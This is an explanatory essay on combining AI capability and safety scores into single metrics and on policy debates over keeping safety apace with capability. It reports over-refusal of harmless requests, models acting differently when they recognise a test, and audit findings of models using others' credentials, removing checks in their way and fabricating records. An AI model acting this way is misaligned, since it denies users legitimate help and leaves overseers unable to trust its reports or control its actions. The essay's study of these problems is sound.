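Suppose testers send each model 100 harmful requests per domain, and the score is the percentage it refuses. Each model complies with 100 of the 400 requests. If every failure does the same harm, the two models are equally harmful and the average is a fair summary.

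Now suppose one domain is biological weapons, where a failure does 100 units of harm instead of one. The model with four scores of 75 does 2,575 units of harm. If the uneven model's weak domain is biology, it does 8,515 units. If its weak domain is one of the others, it does 595. The safety score is 75 in all three cases, but the harm in the worst case is 14 times the harm in the best.

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for weaknesses. The test has the same number of requests in each domain, but attackers who learn that a model scores 15 in one domain will send more requests there. Letting a strength offset a weakness is reasonable when the harms are mild and of similar size, but much less so when one of them is catastrophic.

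One partial solution in the handbook is a geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. The uneven model then gets about 60, while the even one still gets 75. The geometric mean also changes how much an improvement adds. Under an ordinary average, five more points in any domain add 1.25 to the result. Under the geometric mean, raising the uneven model's score of 15 to 20 adds 4.5, while raising a score of 95 to 100 adds only 0.8. But readers still can't tell from a result of 60 that one score is 15. According to the handbook, neither kind of mean is suitable if strength in one domain should never make up for a loss in another.

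The average score in a country index can hide large differences. In the handbook's example, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, Finland and Japan have similar overall scores, 74 and 70 out of 100. But Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scores 100 for patents and 21 for internet use.

A capability score of 90 also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current AI systems "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level science questions may struggle to count the objects in a picture.

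An average can also weight topics in ways nobody chose. If a tester pools all the questions, topics with more questions count for more. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the risks that matter under European Union rules. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

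Most of those benchmarks are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so other tests may still cover loss of control. But a safety score built from popular benchmarks could give no weight to some of the gravest risks.

### Over-refusal

A model can also get a better safety score by refusing requests it should answer. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. It refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. After stricter training, it refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 12% of the harmless ones. If the safety score counts only harmful requests, it rises from 90 to 98. The chatbot now refuses eight more harmful requests a day, but also 9,990 more harmless ones.

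This might be a good trade if the eight requests were for help with nerve agents, but a bad one if they were for insulting poems. The capability score probably wouldn't change, because tests of maths and coding contain few requests that sound dangerous. The stricter version would therefore beat the old one on all four formulas, and readers couldn't tell from the results that there had been a trade.

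A model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests. SafeWork-R1, for example, refused fewer of them after its safety training in 2025. But testers have to measure over-refusal to know whether a model does this. After OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, a higher refusal rate alone wouldn't show how many security researchers or biologists the model now refuses to help.

Averaging over-refusal into the safety score hides how a model fails. A model that answers everything scores 0 on harmful requests and 100 on harmless ones, while a model that refuses everything scores 100 and 0. Both average 50, although the first is dangerous and the second is useless. Testers should report the two scores separately, as Scale AI does in its Fortress benchmark.

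### Errors in the two scores

Combining two scores also combines their errors. A safety score of 60% from 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If every score in the table of four models has an independent error of that size, R's difference of 5 has a 95% interval from about −5 to 15, so R could be on either side of the 45° diagonal.

Ratios are especially unreliable for weak models, because the same error is a larger fraction of a low score. P's ratio of 0.67 has an interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.76. S1's ratio of 1.00 has a wider interval, roughly 0.68 to 1.32, so S1 may be perfectly balanced or quite far from it.

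Grading also adds errors. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models and scored the replies both by keyword search and by asking another language model to judge them. For plainly worded requests, the measured compliance rates were almost the same, at 17.9% and 18.0%. When the prompt described the situation as real, the rate was 17.3% by keyword search and 12.2% by the model judge.

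Whether the wording seemed to matter depended on the grading method. With the judge, 21 of 140 comparisons between wordings were statistically significant, while with keywords only one was. A grader that works well on ordinary prompts may miss the changes in behaviour that a tester is looking for.

### Models that recognise a test

More prompts and better graders won't help if a model behaves differently during tests. Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC was between 76% and 89% (guessing gives 50%), and the newest model did best in each family of closed models.

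*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the models' internal activity.

Even measurements of this ability depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' judgements came from which model had written the real-use transcripts. That was enough to change the models' ranking, so the researchers developed a correction for it.

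Recognising a test distorts a model's safety score only if it changes what the model does. A common fear is that models behave well when they think they are being watched, and some evidence supports this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a blog post by peralice, describes a test that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a few days on the work, used a single test environment, and calls the results very tentative.

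According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a discussion thread, Anthropic tested the effect more directly by suppressing an internal signal linked to test recognition in one of its models. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while random changes to the model's internal activity had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that the signal had been improving the model's behaviour in tests.

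OpenAI's researchers found the opposite in a November 2026 study. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models often recognized the test but misidentified its purpose. Their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that classified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warnings as an attack. The real cases matched the test only approximately, so the exact size of the gap between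 them is uncertain.

These results show that testers cannot make models' safety scores comparable by subtracting a fixed number of points for test recognition, because the effect varies in both size and direction. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment with ten mostly older models. The models followed a rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them, by an average of 5 to 50 points depending on the model. The gap also depended on which value, such as sympathy or autonomy, the rule required them to set aside.

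In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, describing a harmful request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Telling the models that a grader would assess the reply lowered average compliance by about 5 points, but so did telling them that the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's skill at detecting tests was only weakly related to most of their other measures of test awareness, so they advise against summarising test awareness in a single score.

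Suppose P's safety score of 60 comes from a test it recognised as a test. Its risk product would be 27 if its score in real use were 70, and 45 if that score were 50. A reader needs to know at least the direction of the error, and developers don't always report it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema notes that test awareness influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

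Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. His conclusion would follow if recognising tests makes models look safer than they are, but the OpenAI study found the reverse on at least one test. Unchanged scores from a model that recognises more tests are better read as weak evidence either way.

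### Safety outside the model

Even an accurate test of a model leaves out the setting in which people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying that setting. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their central point is that a model often lacks the information it needs to refuse correctly.

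Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may just mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harmful part is the page the link opens, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

They make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. An attacker seeking a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise true stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. In one study they cite, true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy on social media 50 times as much as false information did.

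They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also look for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests from one account, which is easier than judging each request alone. They accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to produce because they are harmful in any setting.

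The argument is convincing for requests that look the same whether the user is honest or not. It is weaker for openly harmful requests, which a model can recognise, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures that don't involve misuse. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* sensibly argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope. A model with that tendency has it in every setting, although the damage it can do depends on its permissions.

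Their biological example is also dated. They were somewhat reassured by the difficulty of the laboratory work, but the UK AI Security Institute now finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting it. This increases the danger without making it any easier for a model to tell whether a user is a student or a terrorist.

A model's safety score depends on how the model is used, so a balance metric based on that score does too. Suppose model P scores 60 for safety on its own, 85 behind filters and account checks, and 5 after someone has downloaded it and removed its safeguards. With capability fixed at 90, its risk product is 36, 13.5 or 85.5, respectively. Its capability may change too, since a model with access to a web browser and a company's files can do more than one that only answers questions.

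As Prandi and colleagues explain, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers distinguishes what a model can do and what it tends to do from its "affordances", the outcomes that its setting makes possible. A point on the capability-safety plane should therefore represent a model in a particular setting, and its label should name that setting.

### The case for one number

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to publish a single number. According to the OECD handbook, a single index is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, lets people follow progress over time, and helps the public hold institutions to account. The handbook also describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators", who value a single number because it attracts the media and therefore policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who think the weights are arbitrary and would keep a good set of indicators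 separate.

The aggregators have a point that people will form an overall impression even without an index. A minister given 360 scores, covering 30 models in 12 domains, will weight them privately and probably inconsistently, whereas other people can examine and criticise a published formula.

A ranking also puts pressure on the companies at the bottom, because a poor result is harder to ignore in a table that journalists can understand than in an appendix. The usefulness of that pressure depends on the formula. With an ordinary average, a company can climb the table by improving whichever domain is easiest to fix, while a geometric mean gives it more reason to fix its worst one. With the ratio, it could climb by releasing a weaker model.

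Comparisons over time require the formula to stay the same. The handbook accepts constant weights for following a trend but recommends changing them when the aim is to set priorities, so one index can't do both well. An organisation that updates its weights as new dangers appear should recalculate the old results with the new weights, or readers will mistake a change in method for a change in the models.

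Another objection to any index is that its data may be poor. The handbook quotes the United Nations' defence of its Human Development Index, that poor data are "an argument for improving the data, not abandoning the index". This is fair when the errors are small or similar for everything being compared. It is less persuasive for AI safety scores as long as the gap between results in tests and in real use can differ by more than 25 points from one model to another.

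A single number is reasonable for getting attention and for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision may depend on one domain whose score is hidden in the average.

### Better ways to report the scores

The simplest improvement is to publish a score for each domain alongside the overall result. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark that grades each system overall on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, which non-experts can understand. It also gives a separate grade for each of 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and bad financial advice, so a school and a bank can look at different grades for the same chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers only single exchanges with a chatbot and that its automated graders make mistakes,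 and they stress that no test can guarantee safety.

Separate scores also make double counting easier to spot. If a safety average includes two jailbreak tests that measure nearly the same thing, resistance to jailbreaks counts twice. A high correlation between two tests can suggest double counting but doesn't prove it. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of companies that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 but may still measure different things.

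A Pareto frontier needs no exchange rate between capability and safety. If capability is desirable, P is the only one of the four invented models on the frontier, because it beats the others on both axes. If capability means danger, the relevant frontier is Concordia's risk frontier, which includes P, Q and S1. R is not on it because Q is more capable and less safe than R.

Frontiers become less informative as the number of axes grows. If ten models have unrelated scores, about three of them will be on a frontier with two axes. With five axes, one for capability and four for separate safety domains, about eight will be on the frontier. Nearly every developer could then claim that no other model beats its own on everything.

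Minimum scores deal with severe weaknesses more directly than an average does. If every domain has to reach 60, the model with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 15 fails, and the one with four scores of 75 passes. People still have to decide where to set each minimum, and it should be higher for biological weapons than for rudeness. But they can debate each one openly, whereas the same decision is hidden in the weights of an average.

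A minimum works better when it accounts for uncertainty. If the whole 95% interval had to be above 60, rather than just the score, a model would need to score about 67 on a test with 200 prompts but only about 62 on one with 2,000. Developers who tested more thoroughly would find it easier to show that their models met the standard.

Error ranges should also cover the choices behind an index. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating the results with different indicators, weights, scales and formulas, then publishing the range of ranks for each country. For the four invented models, the choice of formula alone gives these ranges:

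| Model | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | 4th |
| Q | 3rd | 3rd |
| R | 1st | 2nd |
| S1 | 1st | 4th |

(Ties count as the higher rank.) R does well and Q does poorly under every formula, so those conclusions are fairly secure. The ranks of P and S1 depend entirely on the priorities of whoever chooses the formula.

Published weights let readers see those values and replace them with their own, provided that the separate scores are public too. One method in the handbook gives each expert a budget of points to divide among the indicators. It works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because experts find it hard to divide their points sensibly among more. That would be just enough for the 12 hazards in *AILUMINATE*. The spread of the experts' answers would also be worth publishing, to show where they disagree.

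None of these methods corrects a score from a test that the model recognised. Correcting it takes evidence from outside ordinary tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Infobae reports that the audits use AI agents with a lot of computing power to search for failures, and that they found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such findings are hard to convert into points on a safety axis, so a developer should publish them in words next to the scores.

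## How policy debates use the balance of capability and safety

Politicians and scientists often say that AI safety must keep pace with capability, but they rarely give a formula for checking whether it has. Many believe that safety is behind but disagree about the remedy, partly because that belief can support slowing AI development, spending more on safety research, or building stronger models.

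### "Development and security" in China

Chinese leaders usually speak of balancing development and security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover a chatbot's refusals, the defence of computer networks or the stability of the state. Development includes economic growth as well as more capable models. This balance is therefore much broader than the one shown on a capability-safety chart.

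They make the case most publicly at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as China's flagship AI event. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference and warned that countries must weigh development against security risks, according to AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025). That same week, US President Donald Trump had announced a plan to remove regulations that could hold back private companies. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (Geopolitechs, 2025), and a year later governments signed an agreement to establish it.

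In July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke at the conference in person for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control. In the same speech, he objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far, probably referring to American restrictions on technology exports.

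Near the end, Xi called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, calls this his first known reference to AI-specific loss-of-control risks. She is not sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase. In Chinese policy, "control" has also referred to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

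The line was also a small part of the speech. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' long official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes Xi's commitment to human control but leaves out both the horse and the call to prevent loss of control.

Other readers drew different conclusions from the speech. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, quotes the loss-of-control line as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst who contributed to the same forum as Arcesati, expects stricter testing before release but also vigorous competition. Both interpretations fit the speech, because Xi asked for speed and control without saying which should take priority when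 they conflict.

*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) calls for "the right balance between development and security" and lists 15 points. The first five concern innovation, industry, open source, data and energy. Four later points concern security. One of these asks leading AI companies to advance their research "with prudence" and equip their models with guardrails, but it sets no threshold at which a company would have to slow down. Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, treats the balance as one of the statement's four main themes, according to CGAIG's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026).

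Chinese technical documents are more specific. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, separates risks inherent in AI from risks in its applications and lists technical measures for each. Because it matches protections to particular dangers, it is closer to a company's safety framework than to a balance metric. The framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, when Concordia AI (2026) also reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the forum on Xi's speech, cautioned in July that China still imposed only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products.

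### How Zhou Bowen uses the AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and co-wrote the position paper on the AI-45° Law. He first proposed the law at WAIC in July 2024, five months before that paper, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). He used it to argue that developers should build safety in from the start. He was still making that argument in June 2026 in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, where he criticized companies for building models first and adding guardrails later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

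He objects to the order of the work, which a company could change without building more slowly. Improving a safety score alone would be unlikely to answer his objection, because a filter added the night before release might raise the score as much as a year of careful design.

Xinhua Silk Road states that investment in safety has lagged far behind investment in performance, but gives no figures for either. It describes students at the laboratory trying to trick leading models, for example by asking about the geography of a nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa. The models failed to spot the false information. This is evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show that safety is improving more slowly than capability. To show that, the students would have to put the same questions to older and newer models.

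The laboratory has also used the law to classify risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed risks in seven areas and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. These zones are more useful to a regulator than a general warning about imbalance, because the regulator can respond differently to each risk.

### Red lines and spending targets

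At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, participants have called for both safety spending and limits on AI systems. In Ditchley, England, in 2023, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed on red lines ruling out AI systems that copy or improve themselves, help with weapons of mass destruction, seek undue power, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers about their ability to do these things.

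The spending target is a kind of balance metric, and auditors could check whether a company met it if they agreed on which work counts as safety. Agreeing would be difficult because much of the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions could count as either safety or capability work. The target also measures effort rather than results, so a company could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous model.

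The red lines don't depend on the gap between capability and safety. A system that can launch a devastating cyberattack without human help has crossed one, even if its developer has been improving safety twice as fast as capability. The idea has spread well beyond the dialogues. In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a Call for AI Red Lines, urging the United Nations to set binding thresholds. Lu's comments in the forum suggest that Chinese leaders have more reason to engage with such concerns now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier.

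### Two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the evidence for governments and does not recommend particular policies. Yoshua Bengio led the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts worked on it (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*). Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world behaviour. This is different from the gap between capability and safety, but it makes it harder to measure how far safety is behind capability.

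*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is an agenda for safety research that drew on a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. It states that investments in AI capabilities "continue to outpace safety efforts" and asks governments and companies to invest more in safety research.

They support this with evidence of rapid growth. Revenue from frontier models had risen by more than 400% in a year, and annual investment in AI was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. These figures measure only one side of the gap. Safety spending could have risen by the same percentage and still be very small, or it could have fallen.

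Their evidence about particular hazards is more useful. They report that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and that people can consistently bypass the safeguards on models that outperform PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical tests. A government can see that this combination is dangerous without knowing the overall gap between capability and safety.

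Casper and Mindermann also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which partly undermines the case for simply funding more research. If a company knows how to prevent a harm but doesn't, another research grant won't help much, but a legal duty or an independent audit might. They accept this and call for stronger incentives and accountability as well as research. They don't propose a specific law because they describe the consensus as a scientific document rather than a policy one.

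Agreement between these groups is not fully independent, because the Singapore steering committee includes Bengio, Zhou, Concordia AI's Brian Tse and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Their agreement across national and professional lines is valuable, but it does not show that several teams measured a gap separately and got the same answer.

Tse told Sixth Tone at WAIC 2026 that many experts thought threats and misuse were developing faster than society's defences. His organisation's Risk Index is better evidence than these experts' impressions because it scores both dangerous capability and safety, although it is unclear how much its new version changed the scale.

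### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence in the domains they knew about and gave each company a letter grade for each domain.

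The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the experts' letter grades to numbers on the American scale, in which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. It then averaged the numbers within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
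|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The letter grades seem to be rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it gets a C in the results table, although it gets a C+ in the accompanying text. The difference matters little, since a slightly more generous reviewer could have changed the grade.

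All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The three leaders scored higher than the others mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Reviewers still found no explicit safety strategy at any of them, and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier commitments to pause.

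The index mostly grades what companies do and disclose, not how their models behave. Only four of the 37 indicators are model benchmarks, and all four are in the current harms domain. If every indicator in that domain counted equally, the benchmarks would determine about 7% of a company's overall score. Meta finished ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud despite a lower grade for current harms, partly because it has published a safety framework and they haven't.

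Measuring a company's practices is sensible because they affect models it hasn't built yet, but it makes a low grade weak evidence that the company's current model is unsafe. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a secretive company with excellent internal controls would get a bad grade.

The index doesn't measure the balance of capability and safety either. The institute used a capability leaderboard to help choose which companies to grade, but capability plays no direct part in the grades. Mistral and Anthropic face the same absolute standards, even if one company's models could do far more damage than the other's.

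Changes in the grades also need some caution. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators under current harms, on serious incidents and military use. OpenAI's practices may have got worse, or reviewers may have considered more of its record.

Another of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. Someone who opposes such a ban can reasonably object that this indicator rewards companies for agreeing with the institute about how fast AI should advance.

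### Three remedies for one gap

People who think safety is behind capability have proposed three main remedies. One is to slow capability work. A call titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

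The step Anthropic took alone would improve outsiders' knowledge of its models but wouldn't by itself slow their development. The Future of Life Institute had already criticised this pattern in July, after Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing. The companies would do so only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms, and they hadn't defined what would start or end a pause. Anthropic's later six-week delay in pre-training is a partial exception, since the company didn't wait for such an agreement.

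Companies have a real reason to set these conditions, since a company that pauses alone falls behind. But if every company waits for all the others, none will pause until a government or treaty brings them together.

The Singapore Consensus proposes another remedy, spending more on safety, which is easier for competitors to accept. Casper and Mindermann point out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information although they compete for customers, and that AI companies could share some safety research without losing much. However, research takes time, and if capability is advancing quickly, a safety method may arrive after the models it was meant for.

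The last remedy is to keep building capable models, because researchers need to study them and can use them for safety work, such as finding software flaws for defenders to repair. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report a related argument that American limits on China's access to computing power undermine safety testing there. Chinese laboratories could use more computing power for safety tests, but they could also use it for capability training. Graylin and colleagues found that these laboratories tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, so it is doubtful how much would go to safety.

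A simple model shows where these remedies conflict. Suppose capability rises by *c* points a year, and safety rises by

*s* = *a* + *bc*

Here *a* is the progress that safety researchers would make even if capability stood still, and *b* is the extra safety that comes with each point of capability. The gap between the scores then changes by *c* − *s* points a year. Suppose that *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.4. (This also assumes that points on the two scales are comparable, as the 45° line does.)

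| Policy | Capability gain per year | Safety gain per year | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Slow capability work | 4 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Add 5 points a year of safety research | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Build twice as fast | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Slowing down nearly stops the gap between capability and safety from growing, but safety also improves more slowly. More research closes the gap, if money can buy that much progress. Building faster makes the gap grow more quickly, even though it improves safety more than any other policy except extra research.

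The last result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If the gap is growing and *a* is not negative, *b* must be less than 1, so each extra point of capability widens the gap. Someone who believes safety is falling behind but still wants to build faster therefore needs another argument. They might think *a* is negative because standing still would let reckless rivals or attackers get ahead. Or they might expect *b* to rise sharply once AI systems can do most safety research themselves. Both are possible, but a chart showing that safety lags behind capability is not evidence for either.

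### Those who reject a slowdown

Trump rejects slowing AI down but has accepted some safeguards. According to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), he said in September that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes his administration's policy as voluntary, focused on security, and designed to put adoption first. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so it is consistent with the administration's voluntary approach.

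Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a more moderate position. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. On this view, companies should hold back individual models when they find specific problems.

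Letting each company decide which models to delay has an advantage over a general slowdown, because it doesn't delay harmless products. It works less well if the danger comes from competition between companies. Meta can delay one model, but it can't give regulators more time if its rivals carry on. This approach also depends on each company judging its own work honestly, and the public sees only the delays that companies choose to announce.

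The European Union has delayed some of its AI regulation even as AI progress has sped up. Brookings notes that it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the act's transparency rules took effect in August.

### Can balance justify acceleration?

Critics can object that "balance" makes acceleration sound responsible. If safety and capability have to rise together, a developer can defend any speed by showing enough safety work alongside it. If one developer gains 5 points a year on each axis and another gains 50, both follow the 45° line exactly and satisfy the law equally well. But the faster developer gives hospitals, power companies and legislators a tenth of the time to prepare for each new level of capability.

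This objection is correct about equal rates, which don't limit how fast capability grows. It also applies to political language. A minister who promises to balance development and security can approve both a new data centre and a safety institute without deciding whether development is outpacing security.

Defenders can reply that Zhou uses the idea to criticise companies that neglect safety, not to excuse them. In a country whose leaders prioritise growth, it may be more persuasive to argue for giving safety equal standing than for stopping growth. Lu's account in the forum that Chinese leaders' speeches used to give safety a brief, dutiful mention, and that Xi gave it much more prominence in 2026, offers some support for this. Trump's policies also show that governments can favour rapid development without appealing to balance.

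The reply casts doubt on the idea that balance language speeds up AI development, but a call for balance still doesn't limit how fast capability can grow. Supporters of balance could add a condition that doesn't depend on the ratio, such as a red line or a minimum period for outside testing.

### Is extra safety a waste?

The other criticism is that the law makes parity with capability an upper limit on safety. According to Xinhua Silk Road's account of the law, staying above the 45° line for long would hinder development and industrial use. Taken literally, this means a developer whose safety score is well above its capability score should move resources away from safety. That would be strange advice for a company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon.

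Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't seem to follow the advice so literally. SafeWork-R1 scored well above the diagonal on its safety benchmarks, and the laboratory presented this as a success. The law's defenders can add that safety measures have drawbacks, such as refusals of harmless requests and delays to useful products, so at some point more safety must not be worth having.

Delaying an AI system for more safety testing can reach a point where it does more harm than good, but the diagonal on a chart of capability and safety doesn't show where that point is. Suppose a hospital could start using an AI screening tool now or test it for another six months. The delay would mean 500 missed diagnoses, while the extra testing would prevent 200 errors a year for the next five years. If the errors and missed diagnoses are equally serious, the hospital should wait, because the testing would prevent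 1,000 errors. This holds even if the tool already scores 95 for safety and 80 for capability. If the testing would prevent only 50 errors a year, or 250 in total, the hospital should start now, even if the tool scores 80 for safety and 95 for capability.

The criticism therefore holds against the AI-45° Law as Xinhua Silk Road describes it, but not against everyone who wants safety to keep pace. Casper and Mindermann ask for safety research to keep up with capability, which does not imply that the research should stop if it gets ahead. They also argue that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back adoption. If so, extra safety could speed up the industrial use that the law's upper limit is supposed to protect.
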